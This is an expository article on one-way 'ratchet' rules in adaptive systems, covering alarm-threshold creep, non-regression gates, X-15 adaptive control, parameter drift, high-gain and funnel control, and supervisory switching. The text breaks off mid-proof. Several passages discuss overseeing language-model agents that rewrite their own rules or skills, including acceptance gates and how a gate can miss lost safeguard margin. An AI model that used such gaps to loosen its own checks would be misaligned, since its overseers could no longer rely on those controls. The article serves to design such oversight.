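# One-way constraints on adaptive systems: how ratchet rules are used to stop oscillation and the gradual loosening of safety thresholds

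## Why adaptive systems oscillate or loosen, and three rules against it

An adaptive system is a controller, model or software agent that changes its own settings from data while it is in use. Examples include an autopilot that adjusts its responses to the aircraft's measured behavior, a spam filter that keeps learning from the messages people mark, and a language-model agent that rewrites its own instructions after a failed task. A one-way constraint, or ratchet, is a rule that lets a quantity in the system move in only one direction unless something outside the adaptive loop resets it. Designers use ratchets to guard against oscillation, in which the system keeps swinging between settings without settling, and gradual loosening, in which a safety limit is relaxed in small steps until it no longer protects anything.

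Control engineers use the word "adaptive" more narrowly. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports a definition in which an adaptive controller measures its own performance and adjusts its parameters to improve it. Parameters here are numbers such as the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error. *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025) points out that only these numbers change, while the controller's structure stays fixed. In many language-model agents, the numbers inside the model, called weights, stay fixed while the harness changes, meaning the prompts, rules, notes and tools around the model. In both cases, a loop measures results, changes part of the system, and then measures the results of the changed system.

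A safety threshold is the limit at which a system must stop, refuse, raise an alarm or hand over to a person. If an alarm sounds whenever a reading exceeds the limit, raising the limit from any starting point reduces both false alarms and detections. *Detection and False-Alarm Probabilities* shows this for radar, where the receiver has to tell an echo from noise. Loosening a threshold means moving it towards fewer alarms, and tightening is the reverse.

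### Corrections that overshoot

The error is a quantity's current value minus its target. If a system subtracts *k* times the error from the quantity at each step, the new error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, an error of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and continues towards zero. If *k* is 1.5, the error goes from 10 to −5, 2.5 and −1.25, so every correction overshoots but the system still settles. If *k* is 2.5, the error goes from 10 to −15, 22.5 and −33.75. Each correction is in the right direction but overshoots so far that the error grows.

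Delay makes this happen much more easily. With fresh readings, *k* = 1.2 shrinks an error of 10 to −2 and then 0.4. If the readings are one step old, the same *k* turns a steady error of 10 into −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.1, and the swings keep growing. *Control Theory Tutorial* shows the pattern in a simple feedback system, where a small lag produces oscillations that die away and a larger one makes the system unstable. Adaptation adds its own lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters, and Annaswamy and Fradkov identify this lag as a source of instability.

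A system that picks from a list of options can oscillate too. If two controllers perform almost equally well, noise will make first one and then the other look better, and a system that always picks the current best will keep switching. Each switch disturbs whatever the system controls, and neither controller runs long enough for its performance to be judged properly.

### An alarm limit that rises 1% a week

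Gradual loosening can happen without overshoot. If software raises an alarm limit of 100 by 1% after every week without an alarm, the limit reaches 100 × 1.01⁵², or about 168, after a year of such weeks. A reviewer who looks at any single week finds a 1% increase and a sensible reason for it. But after 41 increases, a reading of 150, which was far over the original limit, no longer sets off an alarm.

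Worse, each rise in the limit makes another more likely. In an invented example, the plant gives one independent reading an hour, and healthy readings are normally distributed around 70 with a standard deviation of 10. With the limit at 100, chance alone produces about one false alarm a month, so roughly four weeks in five are quiet. With the limit at 110, more than 99 weeks in 100 are quiet. The software treats quiet as evidence that the limit can safely rise, even though earlier rises partly caused the quiet.

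The reversed rule lowers the limit by 1% after any week in which inspectors find a fault that the alarm missed, leaves it unchanged in every other week, and never raises it. The limit can no longer exceed 100, so a reading of 150 always sets off the alarm. But false alarms become more frequent as the limit falls. After ten reductions the limit is about 90, and the same healthy plant produces three or four false alarms a week. After twenty reductions the limit is about 82, and the plant produces about twenty false alarms a week. These continue even after engineers have removed the cause of the missed faults, because the rule can't raise the limit again.

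Siemens (2021), in a white paper on alarm management, lists nuisance alarms among the reasons operators ignore alarms, and an alarm that nobody answers gives no more protection than one set far too high. A careless choice of trigger would make the problem worse. If every alarm, true or false, lowered the limit, each false alarm would make the next more likely, and the limit would fall to its floor.

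### Three rules

A non-regression rule rejects a change if measured performance or safety falls below a reference by more than a stated tolerance. If *m* is the measure, higher is better and ε is the tolerance, a new version passes only if

*m*(new) ≥ *m*(reference) − ε.

When there are several measures, the condition has to hold for each, since otherwise a gain in one could offset a loss in another. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, also require the new version to be better on at least one. The test has to run outside the part of the system that proposes changes, and a test run this way is called an acceptance gate. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), for instance, an agent writes a new rule for its own behaviour, and the program that runs the agent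 replays a few earlier cases with that rule in force. If a case that used to succeed gets worse, the program discards the rule, however much it helped with the failure that prompted it.

This rule prevents gradual loosening. In the alarm example, a quiet week no longer decides whether the limit rises. The limit can rise only if the new one would still catch every recorded fault that the old one caught. If the records include a fault that peaked at 104 and the tolerance is zero, the fourth rise fails this test, and the limit stays at about 103 however many quiet weeks follow. The rule doesn't protect against kinds of fault that are not in the records.

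A bounded active set mainly reduces oscillation. The active set holds the options, rules or skills that the system may currently use, and the active cap is the largest number it may hold. A cap leaves the system fewer options to switch between and more evidence on each. If 1,000 trials are split evenly, each option gets 100 trials when there are ten options but only five when there are 200. The cap also slows one form of drift, in which a system collects harmless-looking rules until they crowd each other out. It cannot by itself stop a system from switching between two options indefinitely.

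Outcome-driven retirement removes an option from the active set because its recorded results are poor. *Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies it to skills, which are written guidance that a language-model agent can consult before a task. It scores each skill as successes minus failures, divided by trials, and retires the skill if the score is −0.10 or lower, but only after 100 trials. A skill with 44 successes and 56 failures scores −0.12 and is retired, while one with 46 successes and 54 failures scores −0.08 and is kept.

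The system cannot retire an option until it has had at least 100 trials. Without this evidence floor, the system would often retire options because of bad luck. An option with a true success rate of 70% has about a one-in-six chance of failing at least three of its first five trials, but it will almost never score as low as −0.10 over 100 trials. The floor also keeps bad options in use while evidence builds up. A long wait is hard to defend when a bad option is harmful rather than just useless, and the method in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) retires a skill after two harmful uses.

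Retiring an option mainly corrects loosening that the gate didn't prevent, either because the option passed on thin evidence or because it was good until conditions changed. Whether retirement also prevents oscillation depends on whether a retired option can come back.

### Settings, scores and verdicts

People speak of a "ratchet" when quite different things move one way, and the guarantees differ accordingly.

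A one-way setting is a limit that only tightens. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes such a controller for software agents, which may keep its current thresholds, tighten them or stop the agent, but never relax them. This guarantees that the limit is never looser than it was on the first day. The setting also cannot oscillate. A limit that starts at 100 and falls by 1% of its current value at each step can take at most 22 full steps before a floor of 80 stops it. This does not show that the limit was right on the first day, or that the plant remains safe under it if the plant changes.

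A one-way score is a reference that only rises, such as the best result so far. The settings can change in any direction, but no new version may measure worse than the best one by more than the tolerance. Constraining results this way is closer to what people want, but it depends on the measurement. A lucky high score raises the reference permanently and may then block real improvements. The rule also doesn't catch losses that the measure leaves out. Suppose a tank has two alarms, either of which would prevent a spill. If someone removes one, the number of spills does not change, so a gate that counts spills will pass the change. But the safeguard depth has fallen from one to zero. Safeguard depth, which *Masked Erosion* (2026) calls margin, is the number of further safeguards that can be removed before harm appears.

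With a one-way verdict, a rejected option cannot return. This breaks cycles, since a system with twenty options can make at most twenty rejections. But an agent that writes its own options has no fixed list, so the rule's effect depends on what counts as the same option. *SELM* (2026) moves retired skills to a "graveyard" and bars any new skill with the same name as one of them, but a near-copy under another name can still enter. *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares content instead and rejects candidates that resemble a skill it removed as harmful. Skills it retired as merely unnecessary may return. Zhang and colleagues keep the records of every retired skill so that it can be restored later, which means none of their verdicts are one-way. The choice depends on whether it is worse to readmit a harmful option or to lose a good one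 permanently.

Each of these rules differs from a policy that is merely monotone in risk, though the two are easy to confuse. *CENTRY* (2026), a scheme for regulating AI systems, includes a proof that its threshold policy never assigns a weaker intervention to a higher estimated risk. This property only orders the interventions at a given moment. If the risk estimate falls next week, the intervention may weaken too, which a ratchet forbids.

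### References, tolerance, hysteresis and resets

A non-regression rule must specify a reference version to compare each change against. The table shows the four usual choices, where *s*ₙ is the new version's score, *s*₀ is the original version's score, and ε is the tolerance.

| Reference version | The new version passes if |
|---|---|
| The previous version | *s*ₙ ≥ *s*ₙ₋₁ − ε |
| The best so far | *s*ₙ ≥ (highest earlier score) − ε |
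| Every earlier version | the condition holds against each of them, on every measure |
| A fixed original | *s*ₙ ≥ *s*₀ − ε |

With a single score, passing against the best version is equivalent to passing against every earlier version. With two measures, the two requirements can differ. If one version of a detector catches more faults and another gives fewer false alarms, neither is best overall, and a new version that must pass against both has to come close to the stronger one on each measure.

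Some tolerance is hard to avoid, because measurements are noisy and a rule with no tolerance would reject many harmless changes. But a tolerance also allows each change to make the system slightly worse. If a rule compares each version only with the previous one, losses that are each within tolerance can add up to a large total loss, which is called creep.

Hysteresis is a gap that must be exceeded before a system switches, so that small fluctuations don't cause switching. Alarm engineers call it a deadband. With a deadband of 2, an alarm that sounds at 100 goes silent only when the reading drops below 98, so a reading that hovers between 99 and 101 produces one alarm instead of dozens. exida's *Why should I use an alarm deadband* gives recommended values of 1% for temperature, 2% for pressure and 5% for flow. Hysteresis also works for choosing between options. With a gap of 0.03, a system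 whose current controller scores 0.80 keeps it when a rival scores 0.82 but switches when a rival scores 0.84. Under suitable conditions, the gap keeps the total number of switches finite. Hysteresis is the opposite of a tolerance, because it rejects changes that measure slightly better instead of accepting changes that measure slightly worse.

An outside reset is an action from outside the adaptive loop that moves a one-way quantity back. Without it, every mistaken tightening is permanent. Marín and Chaudhary accept that their controller can over-tighten and leave the remedy to a human operator. The reset has to be independent of the loop in practice, which takes more than an operator's approval. If the software requests a 1% rise after every quiet week, and an operator approves each request after looking only at that week, the limit will reach 168 by the end of the year, as it did without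 a ratchet.

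## Adaptive control from the 1960s to 2002: drifting parameters and gains that only rise

On 15 November 1967, the third of NASA's three X-15 rocket planes broke up over California, and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. It was the only X-15 with an adaptive controller, the Minneapolis-Honeywell MH-96. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls this the only aerospace accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

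### A gain held at the edge of oscillation

The MH-96 calculated the difference between how fast the aircraft was rotating and how fast the pilot had asked it to rotate, then multiplied that difference by a gain to set how far the tail surfaces deflected. No single gain could suit an X-15 for a whole flight, because the aircraft climbed as high as 354,200 feet, where the surfaces had almost no air to push against, and returned within minutes to air dense enough for a small deflection to turn it sharply.

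The controller therefore searched for the highest gain the aircraft would tolerate. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control loop began to oscillate slightly, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation below a preset size. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) reconstructs the rule from published descriptions. In this version, a filter picks out the part of the control signal near half a cycle per second, and a gain computer subtracts a fixed threshold from that part's size. The gain rises if the result is negative and falls if it is positive.

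The MH-96 raised its gain during quiet periods, much as the alarm limit in the earlier example rose after quiet weeks. But too much gain normally produces an oscillation within seconds, so the MH-96 could detect when its gain was too high. It worked well for most of 65 flights. During re-entry, it damped the aircraft's swings earlier than the fixed-gain system in the other two X-15s. In the simulator, it kept the aircraft flyable after engineers had changed the simulated aerodynamics enough to make the aircraft uncontrollable by hand.

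The oscillation was a poor guide to how close the aircraft was to instability. Turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own commands could all produce movement that the gain computer registered as oscillation, which lowered the gain when the aircraft needed it. Gain that stayed too high was more dangerous. At high altitude the gain rose to its maximum, as it should. As the aircraft descended, the control surfaces became more effective and the gain should have fallen, but slack in the mechanical linkage hid the small oscillation, so the gain stayed high. Large commands could also saturate the electronics and mask the signal that would have lowered the gain. NASA found that the system spent most of its time away from the critical gain, usually without consequence. On two flights, though, the aircraft became briefly uncontrollable in roll because pitch control had used up all the movement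 of the tail surfaces that also controlled roll.

### What adaptation contributed to the accident

About a minute after launch, a motor in a wingtip experiment began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. The aircraft slowly turned away from its heading. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet and close to Mach 5. According to a timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), Adams reported a spin at 10:34:01 and came out of it at 10:34:30, in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, and drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

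Barshi and colleagues blame the arcing, not adaptation, for starting the trouble. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground controllers had aborted it at the first signs of malfunction. But they hold the limit cycle responsible for the loads that destroyed the aircraft. They add that Adams would probably have prevented the limit cycle if he had switched the MH-96 off when he took manual control, and that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

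Dydek and colleagues simulated a flight in which one tail surface lost 80% of its effectiveness after 80 seconds. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, left its planned path, fell into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle in the adaptive gain. In their account, the sudden change took the aircraft too far from the model used to design the controller for any adjustment of the gain to save it. The simulation does not fully match the real flight, because Adams recovered from the spin and the simulated aircraft did not. The result is good evidence that one such failure could produce most of the sequence, but weaker evidence that it caused the accident.

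They also designed a replacement that adapts many parameters at once and accounts for saturation. When a control surface hits its limit, adjusting parameters cannot correct the resulting error. The new controller calculates how much of the total error comes from the limit, subtracts it, and adapts only to the rest. With this controller, the simulated aircraft recovers from the same failure and completes the maneuver. The 2008 paper also claims that such a controller would have made all 200 flights safe "without a single exception", but one simulated failure is weak evidence for that. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) say only, in the abstract of their later article *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, that the interplay of controller and aircraft might have led to the crash.

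### How a parameter drifts while the error stays small

The MH-96 had no proof of stability. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) lists an early adjustment rule developed at MIT, then designs based on stability theory, then the discovery that adaptive controllers were not robust. The designs based on stability theory typically used a reference model, a formula for how the plant (the thing under control) should respond. They adjusted their parameters according to the error *e*, the plant's output minus the model's. By about 1980 theorists had proved that these designs were stable, provided the plant had the structure the designer assumed and nothing disturbed it.

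Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, showed how much depended on that proviso. Their example is small enough to follow by hand. The designer believes that the plant obeys *y*′ = −*y* + 2*u*, where *u* is the control signal, *y* is the output and the prime means rate of change. The real plant also has a fast extra response, which dies away with a time constant of about a fifteenth of a second. Slow tests would hardly reveal it. The controller is

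*u* = *θr* − *ky*,

where *r* is the command, *k* is the feedback gain and *θ* scales the command. The reference model is *y*ₘ′ = −3*y*ₘ + 3*r*, which the assumed plant matches exactly when *k* = 1 and *θ* = 1.5. The update laws are

*θ*′ = −*γer* and *k*′ = *γey*,

where *γ* is the speed of adaptation.

If the command is constant, the plant settles at *y* = *r* whenever *θ* = *k* + ½. A gain of 1 with *θ* = 1.5 satisfies this, as does a gain of 10 with *θ* = 10.5. In steady state, both settings produce the same data, and nothing corrects a disturbance that pushes the parameters along this line of equally good settings.

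A small oscillating disturbance *n* in the measured output appears in both *e* and *y*, so the product *ey* contains *n*², which is never negative. The disturbance therefore pushes *k* upwards on every swing. In the update law for *θ*, it is multiplied only by the constant *r*, so its effect averages out to zero. As *k* rises, the output falls very slightly below the command, and the resulting small negative error raises *θ* and halves the push on *k*. Both parameters then rise together along the line at an average rate of *γ*/2 times the mean of *n*², while the average output stays almost exactly where it should be.

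The plant the designer assumed is stable at every positive gain, so the climb would not endanger its stability, but the real plant becomes unstable when *k* passes about 17. At 16.1 radians per second, or roughly 2.6 cycles per second, the real plant's response lags by half a cycle, so feedback meant to oppose an oscillation reinforces it. With a disturbance of amplitude 0.5 at that frequency, *γ* set to 1, and *k* starting at 0.65, a rough averaging calculation shows the gain reaching its limit after about 80 seconds. The gain rises fastest near the end, because at a gain of 10 the feedback already magnifies the disturbance 2.4 times, and *n*² grows accordingly.

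Rohrs and colleagues traced the instability to two "infinite-gain operators" in the equations for the error and the parameters, which can turn a bounded input into an unbounded output. They concluded that a sinusoidal command at particular frequencies, or a persistent disturbance at any frequency, could raise the loop gain until the fast dynamics became unstable. Their argument was unwelcome. When the journal version of their paper appeared in 1985, the editor noted that it had stirred discussion for years and printed a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström alongside it.

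A drifting system can become unstable, recover, and then drift again. Brian Anderson described this cycle, called bursting, in 1985. While the system is calm, its signals carry too little information to hold the parameters in place, so the parameters drift until the loop becomes unstable. The output then oscillates violently, which gives the update laws enough information about the plant to bring the parameters back to good values within a short time. The system calms down and the drift resumes. An operator sees long quiet periods broken by bursts that have no visible cause. Annaswamy and Fradkov still devoted a section to bursting, as a caution, in their 2021 survey.

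### Dead zone, leakage and projection

One way to prevent drift is to keep the plant moving with a varied test signal, so that wrong settings always show up as errors. Pilots and plant operators dislike the disturbance this causes, so theorists in the late 1970s and early 1980s changed the update laws instead, in three ways that are still standard.

A dead zone stops adaptation while the error is small enough to be noise:

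*k*′ = *γey* if |*e*| > *e*₀, and *k*′ = 0 otherwise.

The dead zone is similar to the deadband on an alarm. To set it, the designer has to know how large the noise can get in the output the controller measures. In Rohrs's example, a disturbance of 0.5 appears in the output as 0.52 at the starting gain, because the feedback magnifies it slightly. A dead zone of 0.5 would let the drift begin, and the drift would enlarge the error further. A dead zone of 0.6 would prevent the drift, but the controller would also ignore any real error smaller than 0.6.

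Leakage, which Petros Ioannou and Petar Kokotović introduced as the σ-modification, adds a steady pull towards zero:

*k*′ = *γey* − *σk*, with the same term for *θ*.

With leakage, the designer needs no bound on the noise, but the leak has to be strong enough. In the same example, averaging gives a gain that settles near 1.2 if *σ* is 0.05. If *σ* is 0.01, the leak is too weak to counter the growing disturbance, and the gain still reaches 17. The change occurs at a *σ* of about 0.024. Even without a disturbance, leakage pulls the parameters away from their correct values, so the plant no longer follows its model exactly.

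Projection keeps the parameter inside a range chosen in advance. The ordinary update applies unless it would carry the parameter across the boundary, and then the parameter stays where it is:

*k*′ = 0 if *k* = *k*ₘₐₓ and *γey* > 0, or if *k* = *k*ₘᵢₙ and *γey* < 0; otherwise *k*′ = *γey*.

With *k*ₘₐₓ at 10, the drift stops well short of 17. Noise can still push the gain to 10 and hold it there, so the designer must be sure that every gain in the range is safe and that at least one is good. This is hard when the danger comes from unmodelled dynamics. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues proved that a smoothed form of projection is robust to such dynamics. The proof uses the fact that a system whose parameter rests on the boundary behaves like an ordinary linear system, which engineers know how to analyze. It covers linear plants that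 don't change over time and whose internal state can be measured in full.

Each of these repairs adds something the adaptive loop cannot alter: a noise level, a rate of forgetting or a boundary. None of them is a ratchet, because the parameter can still move both ways.

### Gains that only rise

Some theorists proposed letting gains climb on purpose, while others were still trying to prevent it. Many simple plants are stable at any sufficiently high gain, so a controller can raise the gain until the plant settles, without having to estimate anything.

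In the scalar case the plant is *x*′ = *ax* + *u* with an unknown number *a*, and the control is *u* = −*kx*. If *a* is positive, the plant runs away when left alone. The gain grows with the square of the state:

*x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x*, *k*′ = *x*².

Since a square is never negative, *k* can never fall. To see that it stops rising, look at how *x*² changes:

(*x*²)′ = 2*xx*′ = 2(*a* − *k*)*x*² = 2(*a* − *k*)*k*′.

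Both sides can now be integrated from the start, where the state is *x*₀ and the gain is *k*₀:

*x*² = *x*₀² + 2*a*(*k* − *k*₀) − (*k*² − *k*₀²).

For large *k*, the −*k*² term outweighs the others and makes the right-hand side negative. The left-hand side is a square and cannot be negative, so *k* must stay bounded. Since *k* only rises, it converges, and because *k* is the running total of *x*², the state goes to zero.

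With *a* = 1, *x*₀ = 1 and *k*₀ = 0, the formula becomes *x*² = 1 + 2*k* − *k*². The state grows to √2, about 1.41, when the gain reaches 1, and then shrinks. The gain stops rising at 1 + √2, about 2.41, where the right-hand side is zero. Any gain above 1 would have been enough to stabilize the plant. The surplus depends on how far from zero the state starts. From *x*₀ = 10, the same plant ends with a gain of about 11 and keeps it for as long as the controller runs.

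This argument assumes that the designer knows which way the control pushes. In 1983 Roger Nussbaum showed that a smooth controller can stabilize *x*′ = *ax* + *bu* even when the sign of *b* is unknown, disproving a conjecture Stephen Morse had made that year. In 1984 Jan Willems and Christopher Byrnes extended the idea to a wider class of systems. A common version keeps *k*′ = *x*² but applies the control *u* = *k*² cos(*k*)·*x*. As *k* rises, the feedback alternates in direction, pushing harder each time. Eventually a swing in the right direction is strong enough to bring *x* to zero, and *k* stops rising.

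The plant's state can grow large during the search. With *a* = 1, *x*₀ = 1 and *k*₀ = 0, the state peaks at 2.3 if *b* is +1 and at 7.1 if *b* is −1, because in the second case the controller pushes the wrong way for a long stretch. The ratchet applies to *k*, while the feedback that reaches the plant keeps changing sign. An alternative is to prepare one controller for each sign and switch between them.

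### A constant push and an endless climb

The proof needs *x* to reach zero. A constant disturbance *d*, such as a steady side wind, prevents that:

*x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* + *d*.

Once *k* is large, the state sits where the feedback balances the disturbance, at about *d*/*k*. The gain then grows at the rate *x*² ≈ *d*²/*k*², so that *k*²*k*′ ≈ *d*², and integration gives

*k* ≈ (3*d*²*t*)^(1/3).

The gain grows without limit, though more and more slowly. With *d* = 0.1, it is about 31 at *t* = 10⁶, which is eleven and a half days if the unit is a second, and about 310 at *t* = 10⁹. Anyone monitoring the error would see nothing wrong, because the error shrinks as the gain rises and is only about 0.003 at *t* = 10⁶.

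Fast measurement noise is worse because the feedback cannot remove it from the reading. The squared reading therefore keeps a constant average, and the gain rises at a steady rate. Noise with an amplitude of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the gain every second, raising it from 2.4 to 15 in about 40 minutes.

A high gain can destabilize a real plant, because delays make strong corrections overshoot. The equation *x*′ = (*a* − *k*)*x* leaves out delay, so it is stable at every *k* above *a*. If the reading is a tenth of a second old and *a* = 1, the loop is stable only while *k* is below about 15. With *d* = 0.1 and no other disturbance, the rising gain reaches that limit in a little over a day. Slow actuators and flexible structures also limit the gain, as the extra dynamics did in Rohrs's example.

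The result is the reverse of bursting. An oscillating state makes *x*² large, so the gain rises faster, which makes the oscillation grow faster still. The MH-96 could lower its gain when it detected an oscillation, but a gain that can only rise keeps rising even when too much gain caused the oscillation. A tightening rule for an alarm can stop at a floor, but *k*′ = *x*² sets no upper limit on the gain, and a designer who knew enough about the plant to choose one would have needed the method less.

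### λ-tracking and the funnel

Leakage is simple, but it can cause repeated bursts, as the scalar example shows. With *k*′ = *x*² − *σk*, *a* = 1 and *σ* = 0.01, suppose that no disturbance acts, the gain has risen to 2.41 and the state is nearly zero. The gain then decays at 1% per time unit and falls below 1 after about 90 units. From then on it no longer stabilizes the plant, and the state grows, but it is too small at first for anyone to notice. A little over 200 units after the start, the state surges to about 0.7. This drives the gain back up to 1.7, and the cycle repeats. A steady disturbance would keep the state from becoming so small, so the bursts would come sooner and be milder.

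Achim Ilchmann and Eugene Ryan kept the one-way gain and gave up the demand that the error should vanish. In λ-tracking, which they published in 1994, the controller only has to bring the error into a band of width *λ* around zero, and the gain stops rising inside the band. One version of the rule is

*k*′ = |*x*|(|*x*| − *λ*) if |*x*| > *λ*, and *k*′ = 0 otherwise.

This is a dead zone on the gain. With *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the state settles at 0.1/(*k* − 1), so a band of 0.05 requires a gain of 3, where the ratchet stops. A band of 0.01 requires a gain of 11, and a band of 0.005 requires 21, which exceeds the limit of 15 set by a delay of 0.1 seconds. If the disturbance varies but remains bounded, the gain still converges and the error ends up within the band.

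Two weaknesses remain. First, the theorem establishes where the error ends up, but not when it gets there or how large it becomes on the way. Second, the gain cannot fall without an outside reset. If a single gust pushes the state to 10 after the gain has settled at 3, the gain climbs to about 11 and stays there, although 3 would again be enough once the gust has passed. Repeated gusts would raise it further.

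Funnel control, which Ilchmann, Ryan and Christopher Sangwin introduced in 2002 in *Tracking with prescribed transient behaviour*, drops the one-way gain altogether. The designer first draws a boundary *ψ*(*t*) for the error, usually wide at the start and narrower later, like a funnel lying on its side. The gain depends on how close the error is to the boundary at that moment. In the simplest form,

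*u* = −*kx* with *k* = 1/(*ψ* − |*x*|).

As the error approaches the boundary, the denominator shrinks and the gain grows without limit, so the push back towards zero eventually exceeds any bounded disturbance and the error never reaches the boundary. When the error moves away from the boundary, the gain falls.

For the same plant with *a* = 1 and a funnel that has narrowed to 0.5, a disturbance of 0.1 leaves the state at about 0.07 and the gain at 2.3. If the disturbance rises to 1, the state moves to 0.28 and the gain to 4.6. When the disturbance drops back to 0.1, the gain returns to 2.3. Because the controller doesn't store the gain, noise can't push it up over time, and a period of large disturbances has no lasting effect on it.

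The designer can still make the permitted error one-way by choosing a funnel that only narrows. The constraint then applies to the error, which is a result of control, rather than to a controller setting such as the gain. This gives a stronger guarantee than λ-tracking because it limits the error throughout the run, including during the transient, when λ-tracking sets no limit in advance.

However, it holds only if the error starts inside the funnel and the control acts directly on the output's rate of change, in a known direction. The plant's other internal dynamics must be stable, and the actuator must be able to deliver whatever input the formula produces. In the example, a disturbance of 10 would need a gain of about 23, which is unsafe with a delay of a tenth of a second, for the same reason as before. If a noise spike pushes the reading to the funnel's boundary, the formula is useless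 at that instant. Funnel control prevents gain from accumulating, but a funnel that is too narrow can still require more gain than the plant can tolerate.

### Adaptive flight control in 2025 and 2026

Aircraft designers have mostly used the other kind of fix, bounding the parameters and correcting for saturation. Actuator limits, which did so much harm in the X-15, are still a problem. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) reports simulations of a hypersonic vehicle that is unstable without control. A controller that stayed within the limits but used its ordinary update law went unstable. When the update law was corrected for saturation, the vehicle followed its commands.

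NASA returned to adaptive control with neural networks, which can represent more complicated changes in an aircraft than a single gain can. *Neural Network-based Flight Control Systems* (2022) describes flight tests from 2006 to 2008 in which pilots flew with simulated damage and control-surface faults, both with and without the learning network switched on. The design was so complex, and its behaviour under unexpected faults so hard to predict, that it raised serious concerns about using such controllers, especially in aircraft carrying people. In 2009 NASA started another program to find simpler adaptive methods that engineers could verify to the standard expected of safety-critical systems.

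Tests without a crew can go further. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes a flight in which engineers used the inboard flaps of a remotely piloted aircraft to make it less stable in roll. They wanted its roll errors to double every half second, but only managed to make it neutrally stable. The learning controller flew it after a few initial oscillations, while the pilot on the ground found it difficult to handle. This is encouraging for uncrewed aircraft, although the engineers had chosen the disturbance and could switch it off.

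The old repairs are still used and studied. *Estimated optimality and robustness of nonlinear adaptive control systems under bounded disturbances* (2025) cites a paper from the same year on an adaptive controller with a dead zone. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) covers work from classical neural control to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. Its sources cover hypersonic vehicles, helicopters, damaged aircraft and the X-36, a tailless experimental fighter that flew with a control law able to reconfigure itself. A neural controller may have thousands of adjustable parameters, whereas the MH-96 had one gain for each axis, so it is much harder to determine in advance which settings are safe.

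## Switching between a limited number of controllers, 1988 to the 2010s

A designer who cannot tell in advance which of a controller's many settings are safe can instead prepare a short list of fixed controllers, analyze each one, and let a program called a supervisor choose among them while the plant runs. The supervisor keeps a running penalty score for every controller on the list, including the idle ones, and switches when the active controller's score gets too high. Parameters cannot drift, because each controller's settings are fixed, but the supervisor can still switch back and forth between controllers.

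The scheme works only if at least one controller on the list stabilizes the plant, a condition called feasibility. The crudest supervisor tries the controllers in a fixed order until one works. *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems* (Wang, Paul and colleagues) credits Mårtensson with showing that this method requires no other assumption about the plant. The paper also notes that the plant behaves poorly during the search, which can take a long time when the list is long.

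A supervisor can go straight to the most promising controller by comparing how well different models predict the plant's behavior. *Hysteresis-based switching algorithms for supervisory control of uncertain systems* (Hespanha, Liberzon and Morse, 2003) describes a supervisor that runs several models alongside the plant and adds up each model's prediction errors. It then picks the controller designed for the model with the smallest total. For instance, if the model of a heavily loaded aircraft predicts best, the supervisor picks the controller for heavy loads.

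### Chattering and dwell time

Suppose two controllers both start with a cost of zero. The active controller's cost rises by 1 a second, the idle one's stays constant, and the supervisor always selects the controller with the lower cost. Controller 1 runs for an instant, its cost passes controller 2's, and the supervisor switches. Moments later it switches back. If it checks the costs 100 times a second, it will switch about 50 times a second. Alhajri and Safonov, in *Setting the Hysteresis Constant to Zero in Adaptive Switching Control*, call this endless cycling "chattering" and point out that it can happen even when the plant isn't changing.

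Rapid switching can destabilize a plant that either controller would stabilize on its own. Suppose that *t* seconds after a switch, the plant's state is at most 3*e*⁻ᵗ times as large as it was at the switch, so it may grow before it dies away. If each controller runs for two seconds, the state at each switch is at most 0.41 times as large as at the previous one. With half-second runs, it may be 1.8 times as large, and repeated switching can make it grow without limit.

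One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period between switches. In this example, any dwell time longer than 1.1 seconds is enough. Hespanha and colleagues object that the supervisor must then keep a failing controller in place until the period ends, and that the state of a nonlinear plant can become infinite before then. For the plant *x*′ = *x*², for example, this happens after one second if the state starts at 1.

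Middleton, Goodwin, Hill and Mayne proposed hysteresis in 1988. Their supervisor switches only when the active controller's cost exceeds the lowest cost by a fixed amount *h*. With *h* = 2 in the two-controller example, controller 1 runs for two seconds, and then the controllers alternate every four seconds. Switching is much slower but still never stops. *Applications of hysteresis switching in parameter adaptive control* (Morse, Mayne and Goodwin, 1992) re-examined the method in a broader setting, and later authors cite it for the conditions under which switching stops.

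### A bound on the number of switches

Suppose *N* controllers have costs that are never negative and never decrease, and at least one cost never exceeds *B*. The supervisor switches only to the controller with the lowest cost, and only when the active controller's cost is at least *h* higher.

A tenure is an unbroken period in which one controller is active. When a controller takes over, its cost *c* is the lowest. No cost falls during the tenure, so the lowest cost at the end is still at least *c*. The active controller's cost is then at least *h* above the lowest, so it has risen by at least *h* during the tenure. The first controller may not start with the lowest cost, but its cost is also at least *h* when its tenure ends, because the lowest cost is never negative.

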